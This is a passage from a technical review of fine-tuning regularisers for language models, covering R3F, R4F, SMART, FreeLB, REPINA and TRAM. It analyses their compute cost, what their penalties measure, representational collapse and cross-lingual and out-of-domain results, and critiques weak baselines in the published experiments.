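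They therefore limit the change in the model's predictions instead, and restrict the head so that, they argue, stable predictions imply stable features. Enforcing this limit requires an update of the same form as TRPO's, which takes a lot of computation for a large network, so they replace the limit with a penalty from SMART, Jiang and colleagues' method.

SMART has two penalties. One, which the previous section described, compares the model with an earlier model. The other looks for the nearby input that changes the predictions most:

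average over x of the maximum of KL_S(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)) over all x̃ within ε of x

Here x is the input's embeddings, p(x) is the predicted probabilities, and KL_S is the symmetric KL divergence. Aghajanyan and colleagues keep only this second penalty. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with BERT, an English language model, it improved accuracy more than the first on MNLI, the English sentence-pair task. Accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 84.8% with the earlier-model penalty alone, 85.4% with the input penalty alone and 85.6% with both. On RTE, a similar task with only 2,500 training examples, either penalty alone raised accuracy from 63.5% to about 71%, almost as much as using both.

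SMART searches for the worst input by gradient ascent. It has to start from a random nudge, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when x̃ = x and so has no slope there. R3F keeps a random nudge and skips the ascent:

training loss + λ × average KL_S(p(x) ‖ p(x + z))

The noise z is either normal with standard deviation σ or uniform between −σ and σ, drawn separately for each number in the embeddings.

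R4F adds the restriction on the head through spectral normalisation, which divides each of the head's weight matrices by its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch any vector. A head that stretches one direction by 4 and another by 0.5 would then stretch them by 1 and 0.125. The head therefore cannot move any two feature vectors further apart. R4F does not apply to text generation, where Aghajanyan and colleagues treat the model as having no separate head. For classification, they found no clear rule for choosing between R3F and R4F.

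### What each method costs

Aghajanyan and colleagues also compare R3F with *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019). FreeLB adds noise to the embeddings, adjusts it over several steps to raise the loss on the correct label, and trains the model on the average gradient across those steps. It perturbs only the embeddings, although the R3F paper writes FreeLB's objective as a worst case over changes to the weights, which would make it much like SAM.

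The table gives Aghajanyan and colleagues' count of the forward passes per update, where S is the number of ascent steps and a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R3F and R4F | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SMART and FreeLB | 1 + S | 1 + S | 3 + 3S |

With one ascent step, SMART and FreeLB need 6 units of computation, so R3F appears to need a third less. This count probably understates R3F's computation. In Facebook's *Source code for pytext.models.r3f_models*, the penalty's gradient flows back through both the clean and the noisy computation, so the single backward call does nearly twice the usual work and brings R3F close to 6 units. SMART's total would also rise if its gradient flowed through both computations. R3F still avoids the ascent step, which has to finish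 before the next pass begins, and its two forward passes can run in parallel.

### What the penalty measures

The previous section expanded the KL divergence for a small change in the weights. The same expansion works for a small change z in the input:

KL_S(p(x) ‖ p(x + z)) ≈ zᵀGz

G is a Fisher matrix for the input rather than the weights. Averaging over normal noise gives

σ² × the sum over labels of p × ‖∇ₓ ln p‖²

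The penalty therefore measures how fast the predicted probabilities change as the input changes. Uniform noise gives a third of this value, because its variance is σ²/3.

For example, suppose a model has a single input x and gives a label the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), so the score 4x has slope 4. At x = 0, p is 0.5. For two labels, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) × slope² × σ². With σ = 0.1, this gives 0.25 × 16 × 0.01 = 0.04 nats. Shifting x by 0.1 raises the probability to 0.599, and the exact symmetric divergence is 0.0395 nats, close to the estimate. With a slope of 1, the formula would give 0.0025 nats.

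At x = 1, where the probability is 0.98, the same slope of 4 gives a penalty of only about 0.003 nats. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by making the model's predictions change more gradually or by moving the steep changes away from the training examples.

With two labels, G has only one direction in which predictions change, so R3F's average and SMART's worst case over a ball measure the same quantity up to a constant factor, which can be very large. In practice, SMART lets every entry in the embeddings move by up to 0.00001 in the most harmful direction. R3F's noise has the same size but random signs, so most of its effects cancel. The ratio of SMART's penalty to R3F's can therefore be as large as the number of entries, which is 51,200 for a 50-token sentence in RoBERTa-large. Both papers nevertheless use values of λ up to 5.

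### Noise or dropout?

R3F's experiments use such small noise that the penalty may not explain the method's effect. With σ = 0.00001, the penalty in the one-input example is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. Even if the score had a slope of 4 along all 51,200 entries, the penalty would be about 0.00002 nats. Real networks can have steeper slopes, but they would have to be far steeper for the penalty to be close in size to a typical training loss.

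Rounding could remove much of even this noise. An R3F training command hosted by Hugging Face uses 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.00003 apart near 0.05. If the program adds noise of at most 0.00001 to such a number, the result rounds back to the original number.

The two passes also differ because Aghajanyan and colleagues trained with dropout, which switches off a random 10% of units in each pass, and Facebook's code does not make the two passes switch off the same units. This probably changes the predictions much more than the noise does. In their experiments, R3F may therefore mainly penalise disagreement between two versions of the same network with different units switched off. Zhu and colleagues avoid this in FreeLB by keeping the same units off throughout an update. Aghajanyan and colleagues do not report a run of R3F with σ = 0, which would settle the question.

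### Is R3F a trust region?

R3F's loss contains no term for the pre-trained weights or any earlier weights. In a three-label task, a model that gives every label a probability of one third on every input has a penalty of zero, even if it has lost everything it learned in pre-training. The penalty pulls the model towards predictions that vary little with the input, rather than towards the pre-trained model.

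Aghajanyan and colleagues' argument for the link has two weak steps. To justify limiting predictions instead of features, they assume the head is a single matrix with a largest singular value of 1. They then use its determinant to argue that the divergence between the old and new features is no greater than the divergence between the old and new outputs. But only a square matrix has a determinant, and a head that turns 1,024 features into three scores is not square.

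For such a head, the inequality is generally reversed. Passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them, and often reduces it. For instance, if a head uses only the first of two features, the features can move from (1, 5) to (1, −5) without changing the prediction. Stable predictions therefore do not guarantee stable features, with or without spectral normalisation. If the head is invertible, the divergence is unchanged, whatever the head's singular values.

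The other weak step is the switch from changes in the weights to changes in the input. A trust region limits how far an update moves the model's predictions on a given input, while R3F limits how much one model's predictions vary between neighbouring inputs. A model can change completely during training and still be smooth at every stage. Sherborne and colleagues instead interpret the noise as simulating a small distribution shift. This interpretation fits the formula better, although random changes to embeddings may not resemble a change of language or subject.

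The toy model of fine-tuning shows how this smoothness can affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Its output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and its only training example has x₂ = 0. If we again treat the output as the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, R3F's penalty is σ²v²(b₁² + b₂²). Penalties on the training prediction did not change b₂, but R3F also adds noise to x₂, so it shrinks b₂, and fitting the training example does not counteract this. With long enough training, the output on the unfamiliar input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, which was already too low at 0.79, moves towards zero. The same shrinkage would help if x₂ were a spurious feature.

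### Representational collapse and how to probe for it

Aghajanyan and colleagues introduced the term representational collapse for the loss of generally useful features. They distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, which is a loss of performance on a particular earlier task. The distance between old and new features is a poor measure of collapse, because adding a constant to every feature changes the distance but loses no information. They instead measured collapse with probes, training a linear layer on the frozen features to see what information the features still contain.

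In the first experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. They then froze the network and trained a new linear layer for each of six other GLUE tasks. Either R3F or R4F scored best on every task, and ordinary fine-tuning did worst. The comparison does not include RoBERTa before fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much any method degraded the pre-trained representations.

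The second experiment fine-tuned one model on SST-2, then QNLI, QQP and RTE, probing for SST-2 after each task. The SST-2 score dropped under ordinary fine-tuning and changed much less under R4F. A third experiment repeated the four-task sequence three times, and R4F again retained more. Neither experiment tested R3F, so the benefit could come from the normalised head rather than the noise penalty.

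The in-distribution accuracy results on GLUE are good but less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Aghajanyan and colleagues report that both methods improve on ordinary fine-tuning throughout. But by the median of ten runs, R3F beat well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning on five of seven tasks, tied on QQP and lost on SST-2 (96.2% against 96.9%). R3F also beat SMART on five of the seven.

### Zero-shot languages

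Aghajanyan and colleagues expected R3F to matter most for zero-shot languages, because a model that drifts from its pre-trained features could lose what it had learned of those languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R Large on English sentence pairs and tested it in 15 languages with XNLI, the multilingual version of the task. The R3F and R4F figures are averages over five runs.

| Language | Ordinary fine-tuning | R3F | R4F |
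|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| Russian | 81.2% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| Thai | 78.1% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| Urdu | 73.8% | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Swahili | 73.9% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Average of all 15 | 80.9% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

R4F improved accuracy in every language except Swahili, while R3F improved it in 11 languages, left it unchanged in Spanish and reduced it in German, Chinese and Swahili. The paper does not report the variation across runs, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.3 points is meaningful.

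These gains do not show that either method specifically protects unseen languages. Averaged over the 14 zero-shot languages, R3F gained 0.4 points and R4F 0.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.5 in English. In Sherborne and colleagues' independent test, which used a smaller XLM-R and 20 runs, R3F gained 1.6 points over Adam in English, in Swahili and on average across the zero-shot languages, so the Swahili loss did not recur. Under a minor shift, any method that makes the model better at the task could produce similar gains in English and the zero-shot languages.

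Sherborne and colleagues also compared each fine-tuned model's features with those of the pre-trained model using CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when the two sets are identical apart from rotation and scale. R3F scored 0.66 in English and 0.40 in the other languages, slightly below Adam's 0.69 and 0.44. R3F therefore improved accuracy without keeping the features closer to the pre-trained ones than Adam did.

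### REPINA: comparing features with the pre-trained model's

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, propose a penalty that does refer to the pre-trained model. Their method, REPINA, adds

λ × the minimum over φ of the sum of ‖f_pre(x) − φ(f_fine(x))‖²

where f_pre(x) and f_fine(x) are the pre-trained and fine-tuned features, and φ is a function from a chosen class. One version allows only φ(f) = f, which ties the features to their old values. The other lets φ be a small neural network, so the features may change in any way that such a network can undo. Doubling every feature then costs almost nothing, but squashing all the features onto a line is expensive, because no φ can recover what was lost.

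Razdaibiedina and colleagues repeated the probing test on a larger scale with BERT-large. They fine-tuned the model on each of eight tasks, then trained linear layers for the other 12 in their collection. The table shows the average probe score and a measure of how widely the features spread (the geometric mean of their five largest eigenvalues).

| Method | Probe score | Spread of features |
|---|---|---|
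| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.4 | 396 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 397 |
| Penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights | 43.2 | 484 |
| REPINA, φ fixed | 48.1 | 584 |
| REPINA, φ a small network | 47.1 | 463 |

R3F scored below ordinary fine-tuning after five of the eight starting tasks, which contradicts Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding. The three methods that refer to the pre-trained model all did better. We would expect this from the formulas, since only these methods penalise moving away from that model.

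The comparison has limits because Razdaibiedina and colleagues were testing a rival method, REPINA, and capped the larger training sets at 10,000 examples. They also used a single learning rate of 0.00002, two to four times the rates in Aghajanyan and colleagues' GLUE experiments, though REPINA still did better in a smaller check with tuned learning rates. Their first probe used a different pre-trained model from the original probe, so R3F may preserve features in RoBERTa but not in BERT.

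Better features improved accuracy only slightly under distribution shift. The test used 200 training examples per class and did not include R3F. For models trained on IMDB film reviews, REPINA with φ fixed raised accuracy on SST-2 from 87.8% to 88.9%. It raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points on three other pairs of review datasets.

### Later work on large language models

Developers now often fine-tune a language model in several stages, which resembles Aghajanyan and colleagues' sequence of tasks. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a model through general instructions, mathematics, code and safety training. Effective rank, a measure of how many directions the features use, fell from 0.74 to 0.58 of its maximum. The model's score after brief training on a new task fell from 71.0 to 60.7. Both numbers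 declined at every stage, which fits the idea that collapse hampers later learning, but with only five points from a single sequence, we cannot separate collapse from other effects of repeated training. Liu and colleagues consider remedies such as mixing in earlier data, but not R3F.

Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues come closer to testing R3F's idea at scale in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion weights on 832 question-and-answer pairs, adding noise to the outputs of selected layers rather than to the embeddings. Their loss includes the KL divergence between two noisy passes. Their base noise levels, mostly 0.001 to 0.1, are at least a hundred times R3F's.

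The best settings beat ordinary fine-tuning by modest amounts. Mistral-7B rose from 44.3 to 45.8 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 25.4 to 27.8 on GPQA, a science test on which guessing scores 25. However, the best noise level and choice of layers varied between models and tasks, and picking the best of several settings favours the new method. The R3F-like term, which penalises divergence between noisy passes, had a weight of only 0.1. Every noisy run also used a second penalty that pulls noisy predictions towards clean ones, so the gains cannot be credited to the R3F-like term alone.

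## TRAM and the side-by-side test of all the methods

Most of the experiments described so far tested a model on new data from the same source as its fine-tuning set. Sherborne and colleagues (ICLR 2024) instead tested models on subjects and languages missing from the fine-tuning data. They compared SAM, ASAM, Fisher SAM, MESA, R3F and the previous-step penalty that they call TRPO with their own method, Trust Region Aware Minimization (TRAM), which combines sharpness-aware minimisation with trust-region regularisation.

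### How TRAM sets its radius

TRAM changes one thing in ASAM. It replaces the fixed radius ρ at each step with a measured KL divergence, d:

ε = (d + ν) θ²∇L / ‖θ∇L‖

Here θ stands for the weights, the products are taken entry by entry as in ASAM, and ν = 0.00001 keeps the nudge from vanishing when d is zero. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch and run a forward and a backward pass at θ, which give the current predictions and the gradient.
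2. Run a second forward pass to get reference predictions for the same batch.
3. Compute d, the average KL(reference ‖ current) over the batch.
4. Compute the nudge ε and add it to the weights.
5. Run a forward and a backward pass at θ + ε.
6. Subtract ε and give the new gradient to Adam.

A TRAM update takes three forward and two backward passes, one forward pass more than SAM or ASAM. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a TRAM update takes as much compute as seven forward passes, a SAM update six and an ordinary update three.

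TRAM has four variants. Three of them differ in where the reference predictions come from, and TRAM-Fisher uses no divergence at all.

| Variant | What sets the size or shape of the nudge | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM-θₜ₋₁ | KL from the previous step's predictions | 3 | 2 |
| TRAM-θ₀ | KL from the pre-trained model's predictions | 3 | 2 |
| TRAM-x | KL from predictions on noisy inputs, as in R3F | 3 | 2 |
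| TRAM-Fisher | Fisher SAM's formula, with the Fisher matrix estimated on noisy inputs | 2 | 2 |

TRAM-θₜ₋₁ and TRAM-θ₀ leave no radius to tune. TRAM-x needs a noise level, σ.

### A divergence used as a length

The gradient in step 5 is the gradient of the ordinary loss, so TRAM never penalises d or pulls the model back towards the reference. This is weaker than confining SAM's search to the trust region, which is how Sherborne and colleagues describe the method. A larger d also makes the nudge longer, whereas TRPO in reinforcement learning shortens any step that takes the policy too far. If d were the same at every step, TRAM would be ASAM with that radius.

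In the toy model of fine-tuning, TRAM-θₜ₋₁, TRAM-θ₀ and TRAM-x would therefore all end where ASAM does. With small steps, they would output 0.79 instead of 1 on the unfamiliar input, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

The formula also has a units problem. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so converting a divergence into a distance requires a square root. In the earlier example of a normal distribution with mean θ, a move of √(2d) produces a divergence of d. That distance is 0.1 for d = 0.005 and 0.001 for d = 0.0000005. If θ is 1, TRAM's nudge (leaving ν aside) has length d, which is 20 times too short in the first case and 2,000 times too short in the second.

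For TRAM-θₜ₋₁, this ties the radius to the learning rate. Halving the learning rate halves the update and cuts d to about a quarter. Sherborne and colleagues raised the learning rate for 10,000 steps and then decayed it for 40,000. When the rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, d should have fallen to roughly a hundredth. The nudge would then be weakest at the end of training, which is when Zhou and colleagues found SAM most useful.

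Even at its largest, the previous-step divergence may be tiny. Suppose one update raises a label's probability from 0.79 to 0.80 on every example, which is a big change for one step out of 50,000. The divergence is then 0.0003 nats, while ASAM's radius in these experiments was 0.5. For the divergence to reach 0.5, a single update would have to cut a label's probability from 0.8 to about 0.31. In the earlier two-weight example, ASAM changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (1.05, 1.50) with ρ = 0.5, but only to (1.00003, 1.0003) with ρ = 0.0003. In a network the size of XLM-R Base (270 million weights), a radius of 0.0003 would move a typical weight by a few parts in a hundred million, which is about the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

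Dropout could make d much larger if the two passes switch off different units, as they do in R3F's code. The radius would then mostly reflect dropout rather than the update.

TRAM-θ₀ has the opposite problem on the sentence-pair task. The output layer starts with random weights, so the pre-trained model should give each label a probability close to one third. The divergence of these predictions from those of a model that gives one label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each is 0.93 nats, almost twice ASAM's radius.

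Sherborne and colleagues give no values of d, reporting only that it stayed below the best ρ for ASAM. They infer from this that TRAM inherits ASAM's generalisation bound. Values that small are hard to reconcile with the calculation for TRAM-θ₀, unless the model's predictions stayed much less confident than 0.9. Even if the bound holds for TRAM, it would not cover unfamiliar data, and neither does SAM's.

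By these estimates, the radii of TRAM-θₜ₋₁ and TRAM-θ₀ could differ by a factor of thousands, yet their average accuracies on unseen languages were 75.0% and 74.9%. Sherborne and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence in TRAM-x with distances that have different units. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 75.0% with maximum mean discrepancy and to 74.1% with Euclidean distance. If the radius matters so little, ASAM with ρ = 0.5 should also score about 75%, but it scored 74.0%. Either the actual values of d differ from the estimates, or something besides the radius differed between the runs. Recording d during training and running ASAM with ρ fixed at the average d would show which explanation is right.

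### Language models on unfamiliar subjects

The language-model test uses M2D2, a collection of Wikipedia text and research papers sorted by subject. Sherborne and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, with 112 million weights, on the largest subject in each of the two parts and measured perplexity on ten others. The training subjects were mathematics for the papers and society and social sciences for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia subject has 380 million tokens, which 50,000 steps cover about twice. They trained one model per method to save computation.

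| Method | Wikipedia, training subject | Wikipedia, ten unseen subjects | Papers, ten unseen subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.6 |
| Adam | 24.8 | 26.5 | 27.4 |
| SAM | 24.5 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| ASAM | 24.8 | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Fisher SAM | 21.7 | 23.2 | 26.8 |
| TRPO | 21.8 | 23.3 | 26.9 |
| R3F | 21.8 | 23.3 | 26.9 |
| MESA | 23.1 | 24.3 | 27.8 |
| TRAM-x | 21.9 | 23.2 | 26.6 |
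| TRAM-θₜ₋₁ | 20.9 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

TRAM-θₜ₋₁ has the lowest average in both parts. On Wikipedia, TRAM-θ₀ matched TRAM-x at 23.2, and TRAM-Fisher reached 23.9, a little worse than plain Fisher SAM. The paper's introduction reports an improvement in zero-shot perplexity of 3.2 over all baselines, but TRAM-θₜ₋₁ leads Fisher SAM, the best baseline, by only 0.7. The paper also calls the improvement statistically significant, but with one run per method, no test can show how much of a gap would remain with a different random seed.

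The Wikipedia figures form two clusters, and how the methods work doesn't explain the split. SAM and ASAM stayed within 0.6 of Adam, while Fisher SAM, TRPO, R3F, TRAM-x and TRAM-θ₀ all scored 23.2 or 23.3. In a large network, Fisher SAM's nudge, as its developers implement it, is almost the same as SAM's, apart from any difference in radius. The two methods scored the same on research papers (26.8) and almost the same on unseen languages (73.8% and 73.7%), but differed by 2.9 on Wikipedia.

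The results for TRPO and R3F are stranger still. Their penalties compare different things, yet their perplexities agree to the first decimal place on all eleven Wikipedia subjects and on ten of the eleven subjects in the papers. This would be most plausible if neither penalty had much effect, but then both models should have matched Adam's, and their perplexities were 3.2 lower on average. Some difference between Adam's training run and theirs would explain this, although Sherborne and colleagues describe the same schedule for all. Until someone repeats the Wikipedia test, its large gaps are weak evidence for any of these methods.

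On research papers, the methods differ little, and the pattern across subjects is more informative. Fine-tuning on mathematics made GPT-2 worse on art and philosophy under every method. Among the seven existing methods (counting Adam), perplexity on art rose from 35.8 to between 44.1 and 46.0, so the largest increase was less than a quarter bigger than the smallest. The best method on mathematics, TRAM-θₜ₋₁, also did the most harm, and the worst on mathematics, MESA, did the least.

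Fine-tuning can also make a model worse under a minor shift. The shift from mathematics to astrophysics counts as minor because models that did better on mathematics tended to do better on astrophysics (the correlation was 0.81). Yet all seven existing methods left GPT-2 worse on astrophysics than before fine-tuning, raising its score from 32.4 to between 33.2 and 34.1 (lower is better). TRAM-x also made it worse, raising the score to 33.0.

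Sherborne and colleagues argue that TRAM reduces the trade-off on the distant subjects. TRAM-x had a perplexity of 10.4 on mathematics, the same as Fisher SAM, TRPO and R3F, but its perplexity on art was 44.9, while theirs was 45.6 to 46.0. On philosophy, its perplexity was 42.0 and theirs was 42.7 to 42.9. This advantage is small compared with a rise of about nine points on art, and it again comes from single runs. Sherborne and colleagues conclude that optimisation alone may not be enough for large shifts.

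### The larger language model

They repeated the mathematics experiment with GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, for 100,000 steps.

| Method | Mathematics | Art | Philosophy | Ten unseen subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL before fine-tuning | 16.9 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 19.2 |
| Adam | 8.7 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 19.6 |
| SAM | 8.7 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 19.0 |
| ASAM | 7.9 | 28.0 | 26.1 | 17.9 |
| Fisher SAM | 7.8 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 17.3 |
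| TRPO and R3F | 8.9 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| MESA | 9.1 | 28.7 | 26.7 | 19.5 |
| TRAM-θₜ₋₁ | 8.3 | 25.2 | 23.8 | 17.2 |
| TRAM-x | 8.3 | 25.3 | 23.8 | 17.2 |

TRPO and R3F share a row because all eleven of their figures are identical. Fine-tuning with Adam or MESA made the model worse on average. TRAM and Fisher SAM improved the average by about two points, and the difference between them was not significant. Fisher SAM was best on seven of the eleven subjects, including mathematics, while the TRAM variants were best on the other four, including art and philosophy.

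In the smaller model, the methods that did best on mathematics did worst on art. Across the nine fine-tuned GPT2-XL models, however, those with lower perplexity on mathematics also tended to have lower perplexity on art, with a correlation of about 0.5. Whether a shift is minor or major therefore depends on the pre-trained model as well as on the two subjects. Every method still hurt GPT2-XL's performance on art.

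SAM itself gave only small gains over Adam in all three language-model tests. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues later reported, in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025), that SAM often makes language models worse, even with twice the computation. They found that in language tasks, SAM mainly regularises the statistics of the logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) and does little to improve the geometry of the function.

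### Fourteen unseen languages

The experiment on XNLI, a multilingual sentence-pair task, is the strongest statistically. Sherborne and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R Base on the English pairs and tested it in 14 other languages, with 20 random seeds per method. The last two columns give the gain over Adam.

| Method | English | 14 unseen languages | Gain, English | Gain, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
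| Adam | 83.9% | 72.9% | | |
| SAM | 84.8% | 73.7% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ASAM | 85.0% | 74.0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fisher SAM | 84.7% | 73.8% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| TRPO | 84.9% | 73.0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| R3F | 85.5% | 74.5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| MESA | 84.9% | 73.3% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TRAM-x | 86.2% | 75.2% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TRAM-θₜ₋₁ | 86.2% | 75.0% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| TRAM-θ₀ | 85.6% | 74.9% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| TRAM-Fisher | 84.3% | 74.4% | 0.4 | 1.5 |

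Random variation between runs is not a serious concern. Accuracy in a single language typically varied by about half a point from run to run, so the average of 20 runs is accurate to about a tenth of a point. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 1.6 points, which is TRAM-x's lead over the average of the seven existing methods. TRAM-x leads R3F, the best of those methods, by 0.7 points.

SAM, ASAM, Fisher SAM, R3F and TRAM-x improved the model's performance on the task by almost the same amount in unseen languages as in English, so the gap between English and the other languages stayed at about 11 points.

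TRPO and MESA gained a point in English and very little elsewhere. In Swahili, they scored 64.4% and 64.1%, below Adam's 64.6%. These penalties are meant to prevent forgetting, so we would expect them to help most in the unseen languages, but in this test they helped least there. TRAM-Fisher gained much more in unseen languages than in English, as a method for distribution shift should, but it did not have the highest accuracy in either.

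Sherborne and colleagues also got their good R3F result with noise of σ = 0.1, ten thousand times the 0.00001 in Aghajanyan and colleagues' original experiments. The larger noise could plausibly matter in itself, whereas in the original experiments dropout may have had more effect than the noise.

### A baseline below the published one

The gains above are all relative to an Adam baseline of 72.9%. XLM-R's developers, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), had already published a better result for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They report 85.8% in English for XLM-R Base, averaged over five seeds, and their figures for the other 14 languages average 75.5%. Aghajanyan and colleagues reprint these results in the R3F paper, although they tested R3F only on XLM-R Large.

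Ordinary fine-tuning in the original paper beat TRAM-x by 0.3 points on the unseen languages. It scored higher in nine of these languages, the same in Greek, and lower in Bulgarian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. TRAM-x was 0.4 points ahead in English. The original paper's result is 1.9 points higher in English and 2.6 points higher on the unseen languages than Sherborne and colleagues' own Adam runs.

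The two papers differ in how the final model was selected. Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and researchers keep the one that does best on a validation set. Conneau and colleagues used the validation sets of all 15 languages together, which they acknowledge is not fully zero-shot. Sherborne and colleagues used only the English validation loss, which is stricter.

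In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) show that the choice can matter a lot. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, an older model, ten times on the same English pairs, each time keeping the checkpoint with the best English validation accuracy. The ten models differed by at most 0.9 points on the English validation set, but by up to 3.1 points in Swahili and 4.3 in Thai.

Keung and colleagues also took random pairs of checkpoints and checked whether validation accuracy in English and accuracy in another language had moved in the same direction. They had 88% of the time for French, but only 44% for Swahili, 42% for Vietnamese and 35% for Turkish, all below the 50% expected by chance. Keung and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, because the model keeps improving in English while it loses what it knew of other languages. The shift from English to Swahili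 looks minor across Sherborne and colleagues' methods, where accuracy in the two languages mostly rises together, but it can look major across the checkpoints of a single run.

But model selection probably explains only part of the 2.6 points. When Keung and colleagues chose checkpoints with the target language's own validation set, the best accuracy over ten runs rose from 55.3% to 57.3% in Thai, but only by 0.3 points in Bulgarian and Urdu, by 0.1 in Vietnamese and not at all in French. Conneau and colleagues tested a related choice on an older model, XLM-100, and found that selecting a separate checkpoint for each language was worth 0.6 points over selecting one checkpoint for all. (The scores by language in their table average the other way round, so they may have swapped two rows, but the difference is 0.6 either way.)

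The English gap is the clearest sign of another cause. Selecting on all 15 languages should not produce a better English model than selecting on English alone, yet the published English accuracy is 1.9 points higher. That gap is unusually large, since the published results for XLM-R Large that Keung and colleagues collected from three papers differ by only 0.6 points in English and by 1.0 to 2.7 in the other languages. Selecting by loss may have lowered accuracy, because a classifier's validation loss often starts to rise while its accuracy is still improving. The learning rate, batch size or length of training may also have been less suitable.

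In the XNLI table, the methods gain 0.1 to 2.3 points over Adam in unseen languages. All of these gains are smaller than the 2.6-point gap between that Adam baseline and the published one. The methods may therefore be correcting a poor training set-up, and a better-tuned Adam might have matched them all. R3F's results fit this explanation. It gained 1.6 points in unseen languages over Sherborne and colleagues' baseline, but in Aghajanyan and colleagues' test it gained only 0.4 points over Conneau and colleagues' result for XLM-R Large. This is weak evidence at best, because the models differ in size.

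All the methods started from the same model, and TRAM beat the others in a comparison with 20 seeds, so the weak baseline does not show that TRAM fails. TRAM could also improve on a stronger baseline, but Sherborne and colleagues did not test that, and no one else appears to have published a replication. The XNLI results support a ranking of methods within one set-up, but they do not show how much a practitioner with well-tuned Adam would gain.

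Sherborne and colleagues also tested TRAM in-distribution on images. They repeated Kim and colleagues' test, which fine-tunes an ImageNet model on three datasets, and took the baseline figures from that paper. The best TRAM variant beat Fisher SAM by 1.8 points on Flowers (97.1% against 95.3%), by 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and by less than 0.1 on Cars.

### Sharpness and similarity in unseen languages

Sherborne and colleagues then measured the sharpness of the XNLI models separately for each language. They looked for the highest loss in a small box around the final weights, in which each weight w can move by up to 0.00001 × (|w| + 1). The sharpness score is the rise in loss as a percentage of 1 plus the original loss. If the original loss is 0.5, a score of 2 means a rise of 0.03. They used validation data, so the scores for languages not used in fine-tuning measure the sharpness of a loss that fine-tuning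 did not minimise.

The table also gives the CKA similarity between each model's features and the pre-trained ones.

| Method | Sharpness, English | Sharpness, unseen | CKA, unseen | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.16 | 1.98 | 0.44 | 72.9% |
| SAM | 1.43 | 3.32 | 0.42 | 73.7% |
| ASAM | 2.57 | 2.22 | 0.42 | 74.0% |
| Fisher SAM | 2.34 | 2.62 | 0.48 | 73.8% |
| TRPO | 6.17 | 2.36 | 0.45 | 73.0% |
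| R3F | 6.22 | 2.56 | 0.40 | 74.5% |
| MESA | 2.76 | 5.48 | 0.42 | 73.3% |
| TRAM-θₜ₋₁ | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 75.0% |
| TRAM-θ₀ | 0.75 | 1.92 | 0.45 | 74.9% |
| TRAM-x | 0.61 | 1.49 | 0.54 | 75.2% |
| TRAM-Fisher | 1.67 | 2.02 | 0.49 | 74.4% |

SAM reduced sharpness in English, as intended, from Adam's 2.16 to 1.43. This flatness did not carry over to the unseen languages, where SAM's sharpness was 3.32 and Adam's was 1.98, though SAM was still more accurate than Adam in those languages. ASAM and Fisher SAM were slightly sharper than Adam everywhere.

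Sharpness also doesn't predict accuracy among the seven existing methods. In English, R3F was both the most accurate and the sharpest, at 6.22. Sharper models were if anything more accurate in English (a correlation of about 0.6), and sharpness had almost no relation to accuracy in the unseen languages (about −0.1). Adding the four TRAM variants, which are both flat and accurate, brings the correlation in unseen languages to about −0.5. Eleven methods are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the apparent link between flatness and accuracy comes from the difference between TRAM and the other seven. Sherborne and colleagues also say that neither sharpness nor CKA tracks accuracy.

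Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection applies to this measure because most weights are far smaller than 1, so the box allows nearly the same movement for all of them. The measure also may not reflect the adaptive sharpness that ASAM minimises.

TRAM's very low sharpness is hard to explain from its design. If d stayed below ASAM's best ρ, TRAM used shorter nudges than ASAM throughout training, and shorter nudges should push the model less strongly towards flat regions. Yet TRAM-θₜ₋₁ finished with a fifth of ASAM's sharpness in English.

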